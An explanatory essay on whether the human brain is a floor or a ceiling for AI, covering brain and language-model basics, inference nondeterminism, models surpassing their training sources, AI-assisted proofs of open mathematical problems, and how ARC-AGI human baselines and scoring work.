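# The human brain as a benchmark for artificial intelligence, and whether it is a floor or a ceiling

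## What it means to call the brain a benchmark, a floor or a ceiling

The human brain is the usual reference point for artificial intelligence (AI). Here, "benchmark" means a reference point of this kind, and it means a set of test questions only where the text says so. People compare AI with the brain in different ways. Gubrud's 1997 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of many collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which are properties of the organ. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, instead defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He told Harry Stebbings in an interview that the brain is "the bar" because it is "the only existence proof we have" that general intelligence is possible, according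 to Versolexis' unofficial transcript, *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*.

An existence proof is an example showing that something is possible, without showing how to build it. Hassabis's "so" joins this idea to a benchmark, but the two are separate. The existence of brains shows that general intelligence is possible. Using brains as the standard for machines is a choice, and people choose differently even when they agree on the phrase "human level". One definition in the same collection counts a machine as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and as "AI+" only if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The whole upper half of human ability lies between those two thresholds. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in schooling, culture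 and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to average them. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but a comparison can meet it by specifying the people and the task.

### Brains and language models in brief

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from its neighbours through junctions called synapses. When the combined effect of those signals crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike (Riaz, 2026, *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power as a human brain?*). *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired engineering, uses the standard figures for the brain of about 86 billion neurons, 0.1 to 1 quadrillion synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) and a power draw of about 20 watts. These figures imply roughly 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. Twenty watts is small compared with a computer's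 consumption, but the brain accounts for 20% of the body's metabolic load and only 2% of its weight (Balasubramanian, 2021, *Brain power*).

The popular figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four male brains, a sample that shows only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory applied the same technique to the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. This uncertainty matters less for comparisons with machines, because people usually liken the adjustable parts of an AI system to synapses, whose number is uncertain by a factor of ten.

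A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units, that predicts text. Its billions of parameters are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text cut into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token a little more probable. Further training usually turns the predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the step.

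Brains don't separate learning from using what they have learned. As Olin-Ammentorp notes, a person can take in new information and apply it immediately. A parameter also resembles a synapse only loosely because a synapse is a living structure containing hundreds of different proteins, while a parameter is one number.

### Five quantities, and five possible verdicts

Brains and machines can be compared on at least five quantities:

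- Capability is what a system can do and how well it does it.
- Operations per second measure the amount of computing. For machines the common unit is the FLOP/s, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers per second. A chip's maker publishes the figure; for a brain somebody has to estimate it, because neurons do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers.
- Energy can mean the power a system draws or the energy it spends on a given piece of work. A chip that draws more watts than a brain may still spend less on each sentence if it writes much faster.
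- Data means how much a learner must see or read to reach a given level of skill.
- Speed can mean how fast signals travel inside the system or how soon it finishes a task.

A machine can be better than the brain on one of these quantities but not on another. When Fujitsu's K was the world's most powerful supercomputer, Fischetti wrote in *Scientific American* that it computed four times faster than a brain and held ten times as much data, but used enough electricity for 10,000 homes. The first two figures depend on a conversion from neurons to computer operations and storage that is open to dispute, but a large error in either one would still leave K ahead of the brain on one quantity and behind it on another.

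The brain also compares poorly with computers on speed but well on the amount of data it needs to learn. In a 2012 forum in *Nature* with Brooks and Hassabis, Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimated that signals in the brain were five or six orders of magnitude slower than those in processors of the day. He also observed that a brain needs far fewer examples to learn from. Mobileye's pedestrian detector had learned to recognise people from millions of pictures.

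Whether machines have passed the brain in capability also depends on the task. In February 2026, Hassabis called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when a question is worded awkwardly, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. A claim that machines have passed the brain is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quantity being compared and, for capability, the task.

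### Floor, ceiling and existence proof

The floor claim is that machines can eventually achieve at least what the brain does. The ceiling claim is that machines cannot do better than the brain, or not much better. People who call the brain "the floor, not the ceiling" accept the first claim and reject the second.

A little notation makes the claims exact. Let C(B) be the greatest capability that any machine could reach on a budget B, where the budget covers energy, hardware, data and time. Let h be the human level on some stated range of tasks, and b the budget on which a human brain reaches it. If engineers could in principle build something that does what a brain does on the same budget, then

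C(b) ≥ h.

The existence proof establishes only this inequality. The greatest attainable capability is at least h, and the minimum resources needed to attain h are at most b. The inequality doesn't show how far above h a machine could go or how far below b the resources could fall, and it gives no method or date for building such a machine. The value of b also has to include everything the brain used, which means the years of learning and the very long evolution that produced its layout, as well as the 20 watts a grown brain runs on.

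The floor claim needs only that C(B) reaches h for some budget that people can one day supply. The ceiling claim is much stronger, because it requires C(B) to stay near h for every B, however large. An argument about which budgets are achievable cannot establish it. For example, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* concludes that a machine far more intelligent than people is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computations would need more energy than civilisation can supply. But it grants that such a machine is possible in principle. Its conclusion concerns present budgets and semiconductors, so someone who believes there is no ceiling could accept it.

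The "if" in front of the inequality can also be challenged. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) agree that the brain is wholly physical but deny that a computer can therefore match it. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require measuring the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they exchange energy, which nobody can do. This is a strong argument against simulation, but the floor claim requires only equal performance, which a machine might reach by working quite differently. Landgrebe and Smith reject this route too. They argue that every program implements a mathematical model and that no adequate model of open-ended human behaviour can be obtained. Their case against the floor rests on this broader premise and gets little support from the particle count.

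Since the two claims are independent, a person can combine them in four ways. The table takes capability over a stated range of tasks.

| | Accepts the ceiling | Does not accept the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the floor | Machines can match people on every task in the range and go far beyond them on none | Machines can match people on every task and go far beyond them on some |
| Does not accept the floor | Machines will fall short of people on some tasks and go far beyond them on none | Machines will fall short on some tasks and go far beyond on others, or the person has no settled view |

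The lower right-hand cell makes sense only because a range contains several tasks. On a single task with a single score, it is inconsistent to say both that machines will never equal people and that they will far exceed them, so rejecting both the floor and the ceiling claims for that task can only mean suspending judgement.

The answers can also differ from one quantity to the next. For a resource such as energy or data, the floor claim is that machines can eventually do the brain's work with no more than the brain uses, and the ceiling claim is that they can never do it with much less. An engineer could consistently reject the ceiling for capability, accept it for energy and reject the floor for data. She might expect machines to go far beyond people in mathematics, but doubt that anything could do all of a brain's work on much less than 20 watts, or that a machine will ever learn a language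 from as few words as a child hears.

### Two test cases: a pocket calculator and a bird

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anybody, so the ceiling claim has been false for arithmetic for decades. The claim is only worth discussing for a wider range of abilities. The calculator is no evidence for the floor claim over that range, because it only does arithmetic. It also shows that ability at a task is only loosely related to computing speed and training data, since it performs far fewer operations per second than any serious estimate for the brain and learned from no data.

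A machine can outperform people at arithmetic because people are slow at it and make mistakes. The headroom on a task is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since a careful child can already play it perfectly and no computer could do better than draw against her. On a task like this, human performance is trivially a ceiling because the task allows nothing better, so the ceiling is no evidence of a limit on machines.

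Birds were evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aeroplane, but engineers still had to work out how to achieve it. Birds were not a ceiling on flight, since airliners, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, carry hundreds of people across the Pacific at 35,000 feet. On some tasks, aircraft took longer to reach the floor that birds had set. Carrier pigeons delivered small parcels from point to point for centuries, and aircraft could not fill that role until drones arrived. In a satirical essay, Guzey dismisses aircraft as "incredibly specialized" beside the bird, the only general flying machine. The satire is aimed at people who dismiss AI systems on the same ground, and it works because the description of aircraft is largely true, yet aircraft are still important.

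AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines. The better animal was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, measured by mass carried times distance flown per unit of energy. In 2022 AI Impacts added the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, which reversed this result by scoring 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule, against about 2.2 for the wandering albatross. The monarch butterfly, which has almost no mass to carry, still flew roughly 200 times as far per unit of energy as the Zephyr.

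AI Impacts calls this weak evidence about what is achievable, since the sample is small and neither evolution nor the engineers optimized purely for these scores. It does show that a list of existing machines is a poor guide to where a ceiling lies. In 2020, nature appeared to lead on both measures only because one entry was missing from the list.

### Three uses of the benchmark

The most familiar way to use the brain as a benchmark is to give a machine and a group of people the same task and compare the results. The people's score is the human baseline, and a poor choice of people or task makes the comparison unreliable. The comparison requires no view about whether the brain is a floor or a ceiling, because it concerns what machines do now.

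Forecasters use the brain as a benchmark for computing power. Carlsmith's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* estimates how many FLOP/s would suffice to match the brain's performance on tasks, mainly by asking how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Forecasters can then estimate when hardware that powerful will be affordable. Carlsmith is pessimistic about how robust the estimates are and offers them as best guesses from inconclusive evidence. Even with an exact figure, forecasters would also have to consider how long the software will take to develop, because the brain shows that this performance is possible but not how to program a computer to achieve it.

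The brain can also serve as a design to copy. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, for example, proposes that engineers study how the brain learns with circuits in which signals loop back, in the hope of saving energy. Hassabis and the roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed about this approach in the *Nature* forum. Hassabis wanted AI researchers to study the brain's algorithms, meaning how it represents the world and works on those representations, both for new ideas and to check whether existing methods could belong in a general AI system. Brooks thought the field had gone in a circle. Turing had modelled his computer on a person calculating with pencil and paper, neuroscientists had then modelled the brain on the computer, and engineers now proposed to model their computers on that model of the brain.

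Critics compare copying the brain to "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane", a criticism Olin-Ammentorp quotes and partly accepts. He argues that chip makers are already reducing the energy used for arithmetic as fast as they can, so brain-inspired engineers should look to what the brain still does better, especially keeping dense, low-energy memory beside the computing and learning while it works. On this view, engineers can model particular parts of a machine on the brain without believing that the whole brain is a floor or a ceiling.

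## Whether a language model is more like a programmed computer, hidden human labour or a brain

People usually explain a language model by comparing it to a computer that follows instructions exactly, a machine with people hidden inside it, or a brain. Each comparison implies a prediction about what models will be able to do. A programmed computer can do only what somebody has managed to write down, hidden workers can do only what people can do, and a brain-like machine might eventually do whatever brains do. The comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns how a model runs, the second where its skill came from, and the third how it holds that skill.

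### The programmed computer

A deterministic program, such as one that runs a payroll or a pocket calculator, always produces the same output from the same input. Such programs follow rules that people wrote, and they can perform well at difficult tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined the rules of chess with libraries of opening moves and solved endgames, and it evaluated about 200 million moves a second, as Shashua noted in the *Nature* forum with Brooks and Hassabis.

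Deep Blue, the chess computer, needed a human to move its pieces. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses this fact to show the limits of written rules. The rules of chess fit on a sheet of paper, but it is very hard to write rules for recognising a chess piece from any angle, in any light and in a design the programmer has never seen. Language models cope with sentences nobody has written before but sometimes get simple sums wrong. This is almost the opposite of what the computer comparison predicts, that a model will perform flawlessly inside its rules and fail outside them.

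The arithmetic in a language model runs on ordinary chips and is as repeatable as any other, although language models are often described as nondeterministic because the same question can bring two different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a graphics chip multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. The variation in answers has two other causes.

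One is sampling, in which a short piece of ordinary code picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how random the choice is. The code raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 84% and 16%, and a temperature of zero makes the code always pick the likelier token. This kind of randomness is not new, since card games on home computers have used random numbers for decades.

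The other cause is batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds, and the tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the responses diverge.

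When the company's engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team added the same solution to its own software for running models.

A language model can therefore be as deterministic as a payroll program. The difference is that its behaviour is learned. Programmers wrote the training procedure and the code that does the arithmetic, but nobody wrote a rule about Feynman's birthplace. Training set the parameters from data, which is why a model can do things that nobody knows how to write rules for. It is also why an engineer cannot correct a mistaken belief by editing a line of code. Determinism doesn't prevent mistakes either, because a deterministic model that gets a sum wrong will get it wrong every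 time.

The computer comparison is still the best guide to what people can do to a model. They can copy it exactly, stop it, restore it a year later and run thousands of copies at once, none of which is possible with a brain.

### The machine with a man inside

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court in Vienna, presented a chess-playing automaton, a life-sized figure in Turkish dress seated behind a cabinet of clockwork. The Mechanical Turk, as people came to call it, beat most of its challengers in Europe and later in America. A strong player hidden in the cabinet chose the moves. In 2005 Amazon took the name for a marketplace where companies pay people small sums for online tasks that software does badly. Critics of AI now use the name for any product that looks automatic but depends on workers its users never see.

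The most capable language models do depend on such workers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists to produce training material. Microsoft Word specialists turn old documents into polished files, lawyers write realistic securities filings, and management consultants write sample market research. By the essay's estimate, each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

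If a language model is like hidden human labour, it should be strong where experts have been hired to supply examples and weak where they have not. The essay cites how quickly rivals catch up as evidence for this. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that openly released models were only four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect training data by questioning a public model, but it cannot collect engineering secrets that way, so catching up quickly suggests that data matters more. This is suggestive at best, since engineers also publish their methods and change employers.

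The man in the cabinet thought during the game. The experts behind a language model finish their work before the user types anything, and nobody chooses the words of a particular answer. The accusation of fraud therefore fails against an ordinary language model, but a more serious argument about dependence remains:

1. A model's skill comes from human work.
2. Nothing derived from human work can exceed it.
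3. So no model can exceed the human level.

### Whether learning from people caps a model at the human level

The second premise is false if "human work" means the work of a typical contributor or of the best one, for a reason unrelated to computers. The phrase could also mean everything that people have worked out so far, and this vagueness is part of why the premise sounds like common sense.

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This improvement over a single judge depends on independence. If the three always erred together, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, again with independent mistakes,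 the majority would do worse than a single judge and be right only 35.2% of the time.

A language model can hold a vote of this kind because it learns a blend of the people who wrote its training text. If 70% of writers answer a question correctly, the model learns to give the correct answer a probability of about 70%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a blend beats its sources. Let R be the average score on a set of questions, f₁ to f_k the k human sources and f̂ the model. The model "transcends" its sources when

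R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

If every source is equally likely to have answered each question, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can never satisfy this inequality, because its score is the average of its sources' scores, and an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. The second premise is exactly true in this case. It can be false at lower temperatures, because the code then picks the most common answer more often, which amounts to taking a majority vote.

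Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using a collection of about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained only the moves and the result of each game, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and it forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

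At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the moves in its training games varied less, so voting had fewer individual blunders to remove. Their measure of variety did fall as the rating limit rose. The improvement came mainly from a few critical positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

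This refutes the claim that a model can at best equal its best teacher. It is not evidence of superhuman ability, because many amateurs are rated well above 1500. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

Voting is only one way a model can outdo a group of teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, GPT-2, on paragraphs by simulated experts about invented people and places, so the model couldn't rely on anything it had read before. When trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts didn't know any given fact, but their wrong answers differed, so the correct answer was still the most common.

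People often share misconceptions, and a simple vote then gives the wrong answer. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, as when lawyers comment on law more often than cryptographers do. It can also combine what different people know. If one writer knows that Anna's teacher was Boris and another knows that Boris was born in Riga, a model that learned from both could say where Anna's teacher was born, although neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues find that all these routes require a sufficiently varied set of experts.

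Someone who accepts all this could still argue that a model may outdo each of us but never what people know collectively. The first premise of that argument doesn't hold for a program that learns from play. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself, which *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* equates to 559 years of continuous play at human speed, and became stronger than any person. The rules determined who won each game, and training made the winner's choices more likely in future. People supplied the rules and the learning program but no examples of good play.

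Developers now train language models in a similar way wherever a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding. The model writes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, the program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay points out that the model must start with some chance of success. A thousand attempts will include at least one success about 63% of the time if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but almost never if one in a billion does. Experts' examples raise that starting chance, so the method still needs them. But they no longer limit what the model can learn, because the program will accept a solution that no expert has thought of.

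### Results beyond the available human solutions

Open problems are the clearest test of whether language models are limited to what humans collectively know, because nobody has a solution for the model to imitate. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to propose changes to computer programs and an automatic scorer to select the best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

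Most evidence from 2026 is in pure mathematics, and much of it comes from the companies that built the models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes up two complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao about how companies announce these results. He objects that they report successes and leave out failures, and that outsiders cannot tell how far a mathematician steered the model. The second complaint raises the same suspicion of hidden human labour as the Mechanical Turk. A model's answer may also have already been in print. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice-president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

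Epoch AI designed its own test to avoid these faults. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he judged difficult and interesting. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt at every problem, with 72 hours, $300 of computing and no human guidance. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five. The computing for all attempts together cost more than $220,000.

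Two out of 68 is a low score, but a single success refutes a claim that something is impossible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already described earlier results of this kind as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The low score shows that models rarely succeeded at this level, but that changed quickly. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

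It is harder to judge how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a solution to an open problem often rearranges known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change everyone had missed. Such a solution would be consistent with the view that a model combines what many people know, but it would still be a result no person had reached.

In the most famous case, a mathematician worked openly with the model. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his expertise played a major part in repeated attempts to get closer to the result, whereas almost all the results OpenAI released in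 October came from a simple prompt. The Riemann proof is evidence of what a person and a model can do together, but it does not show how much either could have done alone.

There is much less doubt that the proof is correct. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and outsiders checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code, that two separate tools confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof.

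Other results had weaker checks. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the physics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted it, but OpenAI had convened the committee and had not released the 1,147-page written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge-led team found a mismatch between the Lean code and the accompanying paper for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The team's leader still thought the code contained a genuine solution.

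The model's Yang–Mills proof also depends heavily on one person's work, the techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, people could have produced it without the model. But the cap argument is that a model cannot exceed the human work it learned from, and the proof went beyond that work whether or not Witten is right.

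Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a program can check whether a proof is correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The cap argument still has some merit where the only available check is an expert's opinion, as with much legal or business advice. Even there, people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so training on their judgements can make a model better than their own examples, though probably not beyond the point where they can no longer tell which answer is better.

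### The brain

The hidden-labour comparison explains where a model's skill came from but not how billions of numbers can hold it. The brain is the better comparison for that. Brain cells and the units of an artificial network both combine signals from many others and pass on a result, and both systems learn by changing the strength of connections. Both also store information in a distributed way. A model recalls Feynman's birthplace, for example, through many parameters acting together, and the same parameters help it answer other questions.

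This way of storing knowledge lets a network work from input that is only close to what it has seen, whereas a payroll program rejects a misspelt name. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* describes early experiments by David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland, which found that networks and people guess the hidden parts of half-covered words in strikingly similar ways. The same article warns against reading too much into such similarities. Networks that recognise images and the brain's visual system both build up from simple patterns to whole objects, but engineers designed the networks to work that way, so the similarity is weak evidence that the two systems are alike in other respects.

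One apparent difference is smaller than it looks. Neurons send all-or-nothing spikes and artificial units pass on continuous numbers, but a neuron's rate of firing also varies continuously. The way the two systems learn is a larger difference. Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, a way of working out the small adjustments that training makes to the parameters. The training program starts from the error E in the network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each parameter w would alter that error, which gives the adjustment:

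w ← w − η ∂E/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A brain that learned like this would have to send precise error signals back along the route by which the original signals came, and individual neurons carry signals almost entirely one way. Circuits that loop back could in principle do the job. As of 2019, however, nobody had given a convincing demonstration that the brain uses backpropagation.

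A second difference is that a finished model does not learn from use, whereas animals learn over timescales from seconds to years. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on neuroscience and AI, notes that attempts to make language models learn continually have damaged what they learned first, while people consolidate new memories in sleep with little harm to old ones. A model that has done a job for a month is the same model that started it, although a developer can save notes and feed them back to it as text. Taking the brain comparison literally would therefore lead someone to expect, wrongly, that the model itself would improve over that month as a new employee does.

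Language models also have no bodies. Fellous and colleagues suspect that general intelligence requires a body, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have one. People and animals show that a system with a body can be intelligent, but no number of such examples can show that intelligence requires a body. Every agreed example is also made of living cells, and few people would conclude that intelligence requires cells. A better argument for bodies is that acting on the world and seeing what happens teaches things that text leaves out. This is a claim about what a model can learn, which experiments could settle.

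The 2012 *Nature* exchange is a useful check on these comparisons because its contributors wrote before modern language models existed. The physiologist Dennis Bray, writing alongside Brooks and Hassabis, distinguished building ever more intelligent machines, for which he recommended copper and silicon, from reproducing a human brain with its sense of self, for which he thought engineers would need other materials. His example of an intelligent machine was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was not modelled on the brain. Language models have strengthened his point that machines can match people by different means, but they don't fit his distinction well, because they run on silicon while their basic layout is based on nerve cells.

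Shashua expected brains and computers to remain very different in design. He argued that slow signals force the brain to work in many layers with many parts active at once, while a fast computer can rely on a flat design, a huge memory and brute force. A language model has many layers and does much of its work in parallel, like the brain in his account, but it also learns from enormous quantities of data, like the computer.

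Brooks had a different worry. He said that computing, as Turing defined it, takes an input and returns an output, whereas an animal lives for a long time in surroundings that its own actions keep changing. A model that answers one question and stops fits his description of a computer. Astra's successful runs in Epoch AI's main test are harder to classify. Each lasted about 15 hours, and the model could run programs, read the results and revise its proof. Its actions kept changing its situation, as Brooks said of animals, but its parameters did not change during a run.

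The best argument for comparing a language model to a brain is that an artificial network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. If what a brain does can be described as such a function, the differences between neurons and artificial units do not by themselves prevent a network from approximating it. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* points out that polynomials, which are sums of powers and look nothing like a brain, have the same property. Engineers favour networks because they are relatively easy to train. The mathematical result shows that a suitable network exists but not how large it would have to be or how anyone could train it, and the existence proof that the brain provides has the same limitation.

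## Human performance as the yardstick in tests of AI

A test that compares a machine with people needs a score for the people, and that score depends on which people take part. Chess shows how much difference this makes. The Elo system rates players from their results, and a player with a rating D points above an opponent's should expect to win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the points in a series of games, with half a point for a draw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. The highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By this formula, a program with a rating of 2000 would take about 95% of the points from the average player, 24% from the professional and less than 1% from Carlsen at his best. Even the average player is a demanding choice,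 since many adults don't know the rules.

An organisation is a higher standard than any individual because its members can divide up work that none of them could finish alone. The open problems in FrontierMath Erdős compare models with the whole mathematics profession, since no mathematician had solved those problems.

### Puzzles for ordinary people

The ARC Prize Foundation, started by the entrepreneur Mike Knoop and the researcher François Chollet, builds tests from puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024.

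The foundation's leaderboard lists people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is neither an average nor any one person's score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that works through the foundation's technical report, explains that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved at least part of it. On the tasks that decide the models' scores, an average of about 4.8 people succeeded per task, so the average tester got 53% or less. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about that level with 52.9%, and Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, but both still look worse than people when compared with the leaderboard's 100%.

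ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by design, and is a poor guide to how a typical person would do. In the results listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used to rank models.

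A model that finishes a level scores (h/a)², where h is the median number of moves among the people who finished that level and a is the number of moves the model made. A model that makes twice as many moves as the human median scores 25%, and one that makes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

This scoring gives little credit for play that is better than human. The foundation caps each level at 115% and each game at 100%, so a model that needs half the baseline number of moves on every level gets the same 100% as a model that equals the baseline. A score above 100% on one level can only make up for a lower score on another. Suppose a game has five levels with weights of 1 to 5, and a model earns 64% on the last because it takes a quarter more moves than the baseline. It scores 88% for the game if it equals the baseline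 on the first four levels, and 98% if it earns the full 115% on those four.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original, stricter rules, which set the baseline at the performance of the second-best of ten players and gave no credit for beating it. ARC Prize relaxed both rules in April 2026, partly because one lucky choice early in a game could make the baseline almost impossible to match. It estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The forum user momom2 still objects that squaring heavily reduces the score for play slightly below the baseline while the caps hide play above it, making the score almost a yes-or-no answer. This is a good reason not to read a score of 10% as a tenth of human ability.

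### One model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

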